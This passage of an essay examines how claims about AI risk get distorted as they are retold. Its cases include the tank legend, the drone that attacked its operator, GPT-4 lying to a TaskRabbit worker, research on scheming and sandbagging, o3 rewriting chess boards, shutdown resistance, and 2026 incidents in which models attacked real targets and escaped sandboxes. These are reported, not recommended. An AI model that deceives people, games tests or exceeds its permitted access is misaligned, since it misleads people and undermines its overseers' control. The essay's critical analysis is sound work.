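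The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all the counties that Lim and colleagues surveyed had high false alarm rates, so there was little variation to study. On average about 87 percent of warnings had been false, and roughly 30 percent of participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. Lim and colleagues also relied on people's memories of what they had done, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

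*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that those who received more false alarms became less willing to follow the advice, though the effect was only moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing increased their trust and made them more likely to follow the advice.

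Weather forecasts come daily and can be checked the next day, but people may wait years to learn whether a warning about AI was right, and they hear these warnings from many different speakers. Climate change is a closer comparison in this respect. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck published a collection of 79 dated predictions of climate catastrophe, the oldest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them (61 percent) had passed without the catastrophe, while the planet went on warming. Rode and Fischbeck worried that each expired date makes the public less willing to listen to the next warning. That's plausible, but they didn't measure how many people stopped listening.

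## Anecdotes and studies that did not show what was claimed

People can check an anecdote as soon as it appears, without waiting for a date to arrive as they must with a forecast, but they seldom do. For decades, lecturers and authors told one of the best-known stories in AI, although none of them could say where it had happened.

### The tanks and the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

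Gwern spent years looking for the original experiment and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never took place. Nearly every detail changes from one telling to the next. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows or a mistake in developing the film instead of the tanks. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Every source cited for the story is another retelling.

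The tank story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked in the early 1960s. At a talk about a network that detected tanks, he suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who probably couldn't have answered on the spot. Their method seems to have included a step that removed overall brightness from the images, so the network may not have been able to make that mistake. But the Army classified the project's final reports, and people repeated Fredkin's unanswered suggestion until they were telling it as fact.

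Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks*, which records his search for the source of the tank story, quotes a 1992 article in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he used the story again in a book that year to argue that neural networks lack common sense. Yudkowsky later used it to warn that a system may learn something other than what its makers intended, but he said that he had never found a source and that the story might not be true.

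People have used the tank story as evidence both that AI won't work and that it will be dangerous, and neither argument needs it. The core argument does need systems to end up with goals nobody intended, but the case of the robot with a bucket on its head supports that premise and really happened. Gwern shares the worry about wrong goals and thinks the tank story makes it harder to understand, because listeners come away expecting AI to fail in silly ways that somebody will soon notice. He is more concerned about systems that pursue the wrong objective very well.

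True stories can take its place. Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the program learned to classify the photographs by the bubbles instead of the insects. A popular story about a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow is less suitable, because the researchers deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice. At least one later writer presented the flaw as an accident.

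### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, which needed a human's final permission for each attack. In his account, the drone had been trained to prioritize destroying the missiles, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported this as a "simulated test", and Willison (2023) was among the bloggers who quoted the passage. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, found an Instagram video from 2 June that said the drone "had a mind of its own".

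The Air Force denied the story almost immediately. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the scenario possible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the thought experiment came from outside the military. The fact-checkers assessed the claim about a simulation, not the wider case for worrying about AI, but sceptics could easily use the story as a strong example of gullible alarm.

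The drone story works as a thought experiment. It makes the same point as Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching machine, which nobody presented as real and so nobody had to deny: a system with a task has a reason to stop people from interfering with it. But people can imagine such a drone whether or not a real one would ever attack its operator, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence that one would. A reader who became more worried because she thought the Air Force had seen this happen should return to her earlier estimate, though a reader who had never thought of the reason before can keep what she learned.

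### GPT-4 hires a human

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a *system card*, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The card described a test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

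Vice noted at the time that some details were unclear, but others were less careful. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) describes a video in which Yudkowsky mentions the episode, and spells out the inference viewers would naturally draw: if AI is manipulating workers in March, what will it be doing by Christmas? One later account, quoted in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, said GPT-4's ability to hire a human and then lie to him was perhaps the most frightening of its behaviours.

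Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, checked the original report by the testers, ARC Evals (later METR). She pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and that GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher had done it for the model. ARC Evals also published a redacted transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*.

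| The popular story | The transcript |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 decided to hire a human | The prompt told it to hire one, and supplied a TaskRabbit login and a debit card |
| GPT-4 used the website | It typed commands, and a researcher carried them out and described the results |
| GPT-4 realised that the worker could get it past the next CAPTCHA | It planned to ask another copy of itself, until a researcher replaced that plan with a hint about the worker |
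| GPT-4 lied about being a robot | It did, and the researcher's hint had not mentioned lying |
| The lie got GPT-4 into the account | The worker sent a solution, but the CAPTCHA had timed out |

The CAPTCHA ran out of time partly because GPT-4 had stopped to give the worker five stars and a 10 percent tip.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have ended the run when the model forgot that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs. Whether it's fair to continue depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Evals wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of existing models, and helping a model past small obstacles is a sensible way to do that. But the same help makes the test a bad way to find out what the model would do if left alone, which is what most people thought the story was about.

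The lie is harder to explain away, because nothing in the published transcript tells GPT-4 to deceive the worker. GPT-4 wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then it made one up. It was already pretending to be a person, since the prompt had given it the false name Mary Brown, and the exact wording of the prompts remains secret. Still, the episode is one example of a model choosing to mislead somebody to finish a task, so calling the whole story debunked is also inaccurate.

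The case for AI catastrophe has never depended on this example. It made a deceptive machine easier to picture in 2023, and researchers have since had far more to study in later models.

### Lessons from the talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used the TaskRabbit story as an example of a wider problem. They compared research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

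Attempts to teach apes language began with wonderful anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he begged for an orange. Nobody had asked how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce something impressive.

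Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in more human terms than the evidence justifies. In one widely cited paper, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models complied. The researchers warned governments about models that hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models simply following instructions. In another experiment, models had to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

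Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the cover story. Suppose a researcher tells a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and then tells it to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, people hear that AI resists shutdown. If the researcher instead told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. Summerfield and colleagues consider the two experiments equivalent. That goes a bit too far, because wavering about shutdown, unlike wavering about dessert, is dangerous whatever the cause. But they are right that wavering isn't evidence of a wish to survive.

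The critique makes a mistake about its leading anecdote. It states that the TaskRabbit prompts and transcript aren't public, so nobody can tell what hints the researcher gave. A redacted transcript is public, and it shows the hint and confirms both facts the critique took from Mitchell. The error is peripheral and doesn't affect the critique's four complaints.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He defended anecdotes as *existence proofs*, which show that something can happen but not how often. If a company claims that its model always follows the rules, a single violation refutes the claim without a control group. He objected to the charge that his team had "admitted" in supplementary material that a blackmail experiment was contrived, since they had said so prominently from the start. He also defended using words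 like "believe" and "want" for models. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors, whose own desires are hard to infer from their roles. He replied that users deal mostly with one role, the helpful assistant, so that role's apparent beliefs and desires are what matter for safety. Another researcher added that deception can't be defined without mental terms, because it means trying to make someone believe what you don't.

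The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One demonstrated case of scheming is enough to justify a warning, but a claim about how often it happens needs the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They say they want better evidence because scheming may be a real danger. Vox's *Is AI really plotting against us?* (2025) reported this, but only after telling readers that the team was "throwing cold water on these scary claims".

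In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked outside the laboratory, collecting more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

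The 698 cases counted by Shaffer Shane and colleagues include behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. They call neither of those scheming, so describing the total as 698 cases of AI scheming would be inaccurate. Nor is 698 out of 183,000 a rate, because they searched for posts that were likely to contain such behaviour, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unposted. The rise could also reflect more people giving AI agents access to their files. The study does establish that behaviour once seen only in contrived experiments also occurs in ordinary use, though it found no catastrophic incident.

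### Real systems, real break-ins

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 partly address the complaint about contrived scenarios, because they involved real computers even though the exercises were fictional.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, said that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said it believed. Summerfield and colleagues, worried about researchers who are too quick to see scheming, had warned against reading a model's written reasoning as a record of its thoughts. In Anthropic's report, the same mistake made the models look more innocent than the evidence justified.

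The later assessment also used the kind of comparison the critique had called for. Researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger evidence that they were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When researchers added clues that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often. In a simulated replica of one situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well these replicas predict real-world behaviour.

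The incidents support the core argument because they are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make a capable system behave as they intend. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment this serious. One of the incidents happened in January and the company didn't find it until August, which is a reason to doubt that people will notice trouble promptly.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the premise about power, because the models were only trying to complete their exercises. Mythos 5 looked for money and set up accounts, but only to complete its task. Anthropic also found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. They were running without the safeguards used in the public versions. Anthropic is judging its own products, so it matters that METR has agreed to investigate independently,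 with access to transcripts and staff.

Most of these cases were not escapes, though "AI keeps escaping onto the internet" would be a natural summary of that summer. In Anthropic's tests, somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In the British government's test of Mythos 5, Anthropic explains, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI's models did break out of an isolated environment, in a case the company had disclosed on 21 July.

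### A letter and its first footnote

Anecdotes are easy to distrust. A citation looks more solid, and fewer people follow it up.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter opened by stating that extensive research had shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. That paper is about the harms of large language models, including biased output and environmental damage, and warns against mistaking fluent text for understanding.

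The cited researchers complained about the letter within days. Bender objected that it credited language models with what her paper had warned readers not to see in them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation meant only that the cited person supported that particular sentence.

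But the sentence contained the disputed phrase. The paper supports the claim that AI can do serious harm, though not the claim that the harm comes from machines rivalling human intelligence. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors later argued that the letter distracted people from the harms of existing systems. Removing the citation doesn't weaken the core argument, since a paper about biased text was never evidence about losing control of superhuman machines. But the letter lost the appearance of support from the field's best-known critics, which had been more useful than any evidence in the paper.

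### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10 percent chance of extinction?

The same month, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* about a survey of more than 700 leading academics and researchers behind the top AI companies. They reported that half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In speeches and posts this soon became "half of AI researchers think there's a 10 percent chance AI will kill us all".

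The survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invited about 4,300 people who had published at either of two big machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) answered. Publishing at such a conference doesn't make someone a leading academic, and many of the people who do are students. The 10 percent figure came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, which AI Impacts put to only some of the participants. Mitchell, who traced the claim to its source in April 2023, found that 162 people had answered that question, so the "half" in the claim was 81 people.

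The wording also made a difference. A separate group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause the same outcome for *any* reason, and its median was 5 percent. Losing control is only one possible reason, so the chance of the outcome happening that way can't actually be higher than the chance of it happening at all because of AI. People seem to give a higher figure when a question describes a particular way for things to go wrong.

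The 17 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose half of those who replied gave at least 10 percent. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the true share would be 0.17 × 0.5, or 8.5 percent. If all of them would have, it would be 91.5 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey doesn't show how the 83 percent who didn't reply differ from the rest.

A larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023 supported the claim more than its critics might have expected. It had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 percent on most questions and again 10 percent on the one about control. The response rate was about 15 percent, so the larger sample doesn't remove the doubt about whether respondents were representative.

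A careful version of the claim would be that between a third and a half of AI researchers who answer surveys put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. It is still remarkable that so many researchers believe this about their own work. None of the five sentences of the core argument depends on a poll, but the commuter with the leaflet can't judge those sentences himself, so he has the most to lose when somebody overstates a poll result.

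### Citations about bioterrorism

In November 2023 the blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science?* on LessWrong. Several policy papers had argued that companies shouldn't release the most capable AI models for anyone to download, partly because terrorists might use them to make biological weapons. 1a3orn took one of these papers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and read everything it cited on that risk.

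Some of the citations led to Anthropic, which had tested its own models and described its conclusions without publishing the data. Most of the others led back, directly or through other papers, to one classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots provided worrying information, but the exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had made anything easier. 1a3orn concluded that the long list of references gave an illusion of evidence, and pointed out that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for nearly all of the weak papers.

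This criticism of the citations was fair, but it was less damaging to the recommendation, which concerned future models that nobody could yet test. Defenders could reasonably say that a government should think about such models before they exist, but then they needed to present the risk as a forecast, not a finding.

Hong and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

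That result could now be misreported in the same way, as evidence that AI doesn't help people make biological weapons. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being a moderate hindrance or a substantial help. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

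The argument about misaligned AI doesn't involve terrorists, so the problems in the footnotes don't weaken it. But the evidence about biology matters a great deal to the case for banning downloadable models, because preventing this kind of misuse is one of the main reasons for a ban.

### The 80 percent that MIT took down

In 2025 a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security released a working paper claiming that AI was behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They said the figure came from examining some 2,800 attacks.

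Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows ransomware gangs, read the MIT Sloan paper that autumn and called it ridiculous. The paper said almost every major gang used AI but gave no evidence, and its examples included Emotet, a criminal operation that peaked well before current AI tools existed. Other specialists also criticized the paper, and MIT Sloan removed it from its website. The critics were mostly objecting to the security industry's habit of using AI to frighten customers. The core argument about AI risk concerns AI doing things people don't intend, while criminals who use AI are doing what they intend with it, so the argument doesn't depend on whether 80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI.

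### Where the qualifications go

In nearly all of these cases, somebody close to the source had stated the limits. The Dreyfus brothers wrote "legend", the survey reported its response rate, and ARC Evals explained that people had helped GPT-4. A qualification can disappear even if most people who repeat a story are careful. If each teller has an 80 percent chance of keeping it, it has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of surviving five retellings. Tellers are more likely to drop the word "legend" than the tank, because the story still works without that word.

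These stories use a single vivid example to support a general claim. One lie to one worker is taken to show what AI does to people, and an hour in a classroom is taken to show what AI does for terrorists. Some people who tell these stories know about the problem. In 1998 the programmer Neil Fraser told the tank story at length, added that it might be apocryphal, and said that this didn't really matter because the story illustrated the point so well.

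Debunkings lose their qualifications in the same way. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports Mitchell's objection that Friedman's warnings about superintelligence relied on debunked examples, such as chatbots with hidden agendas. She may well be right about his examples, but a reader who remembers only that somebody debunked the stories about deceptive AI will be badly prepared for the transcript in which GPT-4 decides to claim that it has poor eyesight.

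## How one speaker's mistake is charged to a whole field

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, scientists cite its authors' earlier papers less, even though the retraction doesn't make those papers any less sound. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) traced 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors who each had a single retracted paper. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had been cited at almost the same rate. After the retraction, the earlier papers received on average 6.9 percent fewer citations a year than the comparison papers.

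The loss in citations grew from 4.7 percent in the first two years to 12.5 percent after five or more. Earlier papers connected to the retracted one by a chain of three or four citations through the same author's work lost 14.3 percent. The average author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost 2.36 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.88 that the retracted paper itself lost.

The earlier papers lost citations only when somebody other than the authors reported the error. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-reported errors may be easier to excuse. Some of the penalty is therefore justified under the reliability model. A drop in citations isn't quite a drop in belief, though, since a reader can still believe a paper but cite a safer one.

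In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) studied how a retraction affected earlier papers on closely related subjects that had no part in the error. These papers suffered a lasting 5 to 10 percent loss of citations. The loss was larger when the retracted paper involved misconduct than when the mistake was honest. Some researchers may simply have left the subject because its most exciting result had been retracted. But if specialists who can read the papers for themselves turn away from related work, it would be surprising if lay readers were more discriminating.

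### A wrong date and a thousand emails

The best-known public cases come from climate science. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a volume of nearly a thousand pages on the effects of warming. In one paragraph, the panel wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the planet kept warming at its current rate. It had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. An older study had given the year 2350 for a much broader loss of ice, so somebody may have swapped the digits. Glaciologists later calculated that the glaciers would have to melt about 25 times as fast as they had in the late twentieth century to disappear by 2035.

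The date was a peripheral claim. The evidence that people are warming the planet was in a different volume and didn't rely on it. But the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made the mistake more damaging. When a report for the Indian government questioned the alarm about these glaciers in November 2009, he called the report "voodoo science". The panel withdrew the date two months later.

That same November, somebody released more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one from 1999, the unit's director mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was referring to some tree-ring records that stop matching thermometers after about 1960. He had covered the mismatch on a graph by joining thermometer readings to the tree-ring data, but many people thought he meant a decline in temperature. The affair became known as Climategate.

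Several inquiries followed. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt. It also found that they had been far too reluctant to share information, and that the graph was misleading because nobody had explained the join. The critics had found real faults, but much smaller ones than they claimed.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from late 2008 and the turn of 2010. Between the surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and trust in scientists also fell. Fewer than a third of respondents had heard about the Climategate emails. About half of those who had, or roughly one adult in seven, said the story had made them trust climate scientists less. Those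 who lost trust were mostly political conservatives or people with strongly individualistic views, groups that were already more doubtful about climate change. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

The emails can't explain most of the 14-point fall. The Pew Research Center had found a fall of the same size on a slightly different question in October 2009, a month before anybody read the emails. Leiserowitz and colleagues list other likely causes, including the recession and unusual weather. Asking people whether a scandal changed their minds is also a doubtful way to find out, because someone who never trusted climate scientists has a motive to say it did.

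The fall didn't last. In later surveys by the same team, the share who thought warming was happening rose to 61 percent by June 2010 and 70 percent by September 2012. The effect of the glacier mistake is even less clear, because the second survey finished in early January 2010, before most people had heard of the mistake.

### The weak man

One paragraph about glaciers can make climate scientists seem untrustworthy only if somebody picks it out of a thousand pages. A *weak man* is the worst argument actually made for a view, attacked as if it were the best one. It differs from a straw man, which is an argument nobody made. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), Alexander explains that the tactic works so well because the critic can truthfully say that somebody holds the view, and anyone who objects seems to be defending it. People who hear enough attacks on a group's worst members start to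 think of those members whenever someone mentions the group.

A critic who looks for a weak man will nearly always find one. Suppose 200 people write publicly about the dangers of AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of saying something foolish in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If they were all twice as careful, with a 1 percent chance each, it would still be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. So one foolish remark hardly helps a reader tell a careless field from a careful one, because the likelihood ratio is only about 1.13, barely more than that of the Rotterdam story.

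Each time other people repeat a speaker's mistake, it feels more common, even when ten articles all describe the same one. Several newspapers repeated an error of their own in this way when they covered the revised "AI 2027" forecasts in January 2026.

Finally, the audience forgets who said what. A glaciologist, a campaigning group and a UN panel become "they", and "they" said the ice would be gone by 2035. Grouping speakers this way is reasonable only as far as they share their evidence. If the whole field took its dates from one magazine article, a mistake in the article would undermine everyone's dates. People who warn about AI do borrow from each other, as the biosecurity papers did with the classroom exercise at MIT. But the engineer at the station borrowed nothing from the leaflet, so the Rotterdam story is no evidence against a warning of her own.

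### Seven posts and 169 million views

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this wasn't a marketing stunt. The thread had 169 million views five days later, when paddo (2026) wrote about it in *I Agree With Jacob*.

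Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about what people there believe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply, in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's decade ran to about 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline was the end of 2030 at the latest. paddo, who was sympathetic to both men, merged the two timeframes and reported Hubinger's figure as the chance of extinction "this decade".

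Some critics attacked Coxon's work history. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Coxon had already said, in an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. If his account is right, "six weeks" is wrong and "a few months" is correct. Coxon wrote in his thread that he had spent "the last three years" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would mean about two years and eight months at OpenAI. That's accurate, but the phrase came right after the news that he was leaving Anthropic, so a hasty reader could easily have thought he was a long-time employee there.

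How much the length of Coxon's employment matters depends on which of his claims you are judging. When he reports that senior people express fears in private which they tone down for the press, we have to take his word for it, and four months is a short time to learn what a company's leaders say in private. But he had spent much longer at OpenAI, and Hubinger publicly confirmed the main point about Anthropic. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Once more senior people have said the same thing under their own names, the length of Coxon's employment no longer matters for that claim.

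His charge that neither company is acting responsibly is harder to confirm. The headline on Mills's story calls him a whistleblower, which leads readers to expect evidence of wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he had produced no emails, no screenshots and no example of a company ignoring a warning. He may not have had any. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about where the pressure to race would lead. Stanciuc describes his position more accurately than the headline does, as a belief that the safety work is real but inadequate and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

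None of this bears on the argument for catastrophe, which Coxon barely makes in the thread. He says that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and that nobody rigorously understands a superintelligent system's mind. Those are short versions of the premises about ability and alignment. He doesn't explain why such a system would want to harm people or how it would kill all of them. Marcus complained about the same gap after Coxon's television interview.

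The science writer Philip Ball noticed the same gap. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he recounts that CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, and Coxon cited the case in which an OpenAI model hacked the data platform Hugging Face. Ball says he could have told that story himself, since it involved no inside knowledge. This is a good point, but it also undermines the attacks on Coxon's CV, because if his reasons are public, readers can judge them without knowing how long he worked anywhere.

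### The critics' own mistakes

In the headline of Forlini's article, Coxon claims that AI could kill us all by 2030, but he wrote that the people building it believe this. That's a small slip, and in interviews he has sounded nearly as worried as they are. Her complaint that he fails to say what anyone should do is a more serious error. Coxon wrote that agreements between American companies on the pace of development had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. His proposals are vague, as Forlini says of the whole thread, but she left out a major one, the ban on improving AI.

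In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes Coxon and Hubinger as possibly "mere foot soldiers". The description suits Coxon, who was four months into a job at Anthropic, but not Hubinger. He heads the company's alignment science, so his opinion on whether Anthropic can align a superintelligence is about as well informed as any.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026), who writes about technology risks, argues that people always allow for the possibility of disaster because nobody can rule it out. As an example, he says that a study by the research organisation RAND found "no evidence" that AI could cause extinction. But in the sentence he quotes, RAND reports only that it couldn't show in any of its scenarios that AI could *definitely* threaten humanity with extinction, and that it couldn't rule this out either. Failing to show that something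 could definitely happen is different from finding no evidence that it could.

These errors should count a little against the people who made them, as anyone's would. Hamiel misread RAND, but his general point still holds, because "we can't rule it out" is weak support for a large probability. It would be just as silly to conclude from these errors that critics of AI risk in general misread their sources.

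### Do failed predictions and sales pitches discredit the warning?

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the bluntest case for distrust. He argues that the technology industry has a long record of bad predictions. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, Mark Zuckerberg said we would soon be working and shopping in the metaverse, and about fifteen years ago Elon Musk promised a man on Mars within ten years. Jones also argues that the industry benefits from frightening people, a tactic he calls "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Now the industry says AI might kill everyone, and Jones sees no reason to believe this either.

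Nearly all the predictions that Jones dates or describes in detail are promises. They show that technology executives exaggerate how quickly their products will improve, so readers should discount those executives' forecasts. The promises are weak evidence of whether safety researchers exaggerate danger. Gates made his spam forecast when Coxon was about five years old, and Jones can treat it as part of Coxon's record only because he puts both of them in a single category, "Tech Bros".

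Jones also lists old warnings about job losses and loss of control, and says none has come true. He's right that AI hasn't caused the mass unemployment that some people predicted. But the fact that people are still in control doesn't refute a warning that gave no date for losing it. And if bad forecasts count against a view, they also count against the view that progress would be slow, because Todd found that forecasters who held it had recently done worse than company leaders.

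Both Jones and Hamiel say there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That was too strong when they wrote it, since companies were already reporting that AI did much of their research and coding. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out within two weeks of Jones's essay, made the claim even harder to defend. AI that speeds up human researchers is some evidence of self-improvement, though it falls short of AI that improves itself without them.

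The commercial motive is a better reason for doubt. Tenbarge calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Hamiel points out that the companies didn't try to discredit Coxon, and concludes that they think talk of doom is good for business. Jones adds that calls for regulation may be meant to burden smaller rivals.

A motive to exaggerate can make a company's warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. If the critics are right that a company would issue warnings whether or not its product was dangerous, a reader who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent should stay at 10 percent after hearing one. If the company would warn 90 percent of the time when there was a danger and 60 percent of the time when there wasn't, she should rise to about 14 percent. She should go below 10 percent only if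 companies are more likely to warn when there's no danger, which none of the critics argues.

The motive also doesn't fit Coxon well. He left Anthropic before he owned any of it, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the ban he suggested would probably hurt those shares, and so would his accusation that OpenAI isn't acting responsibly. This is decent evidence that he means what he says, though no evidence that he is right.

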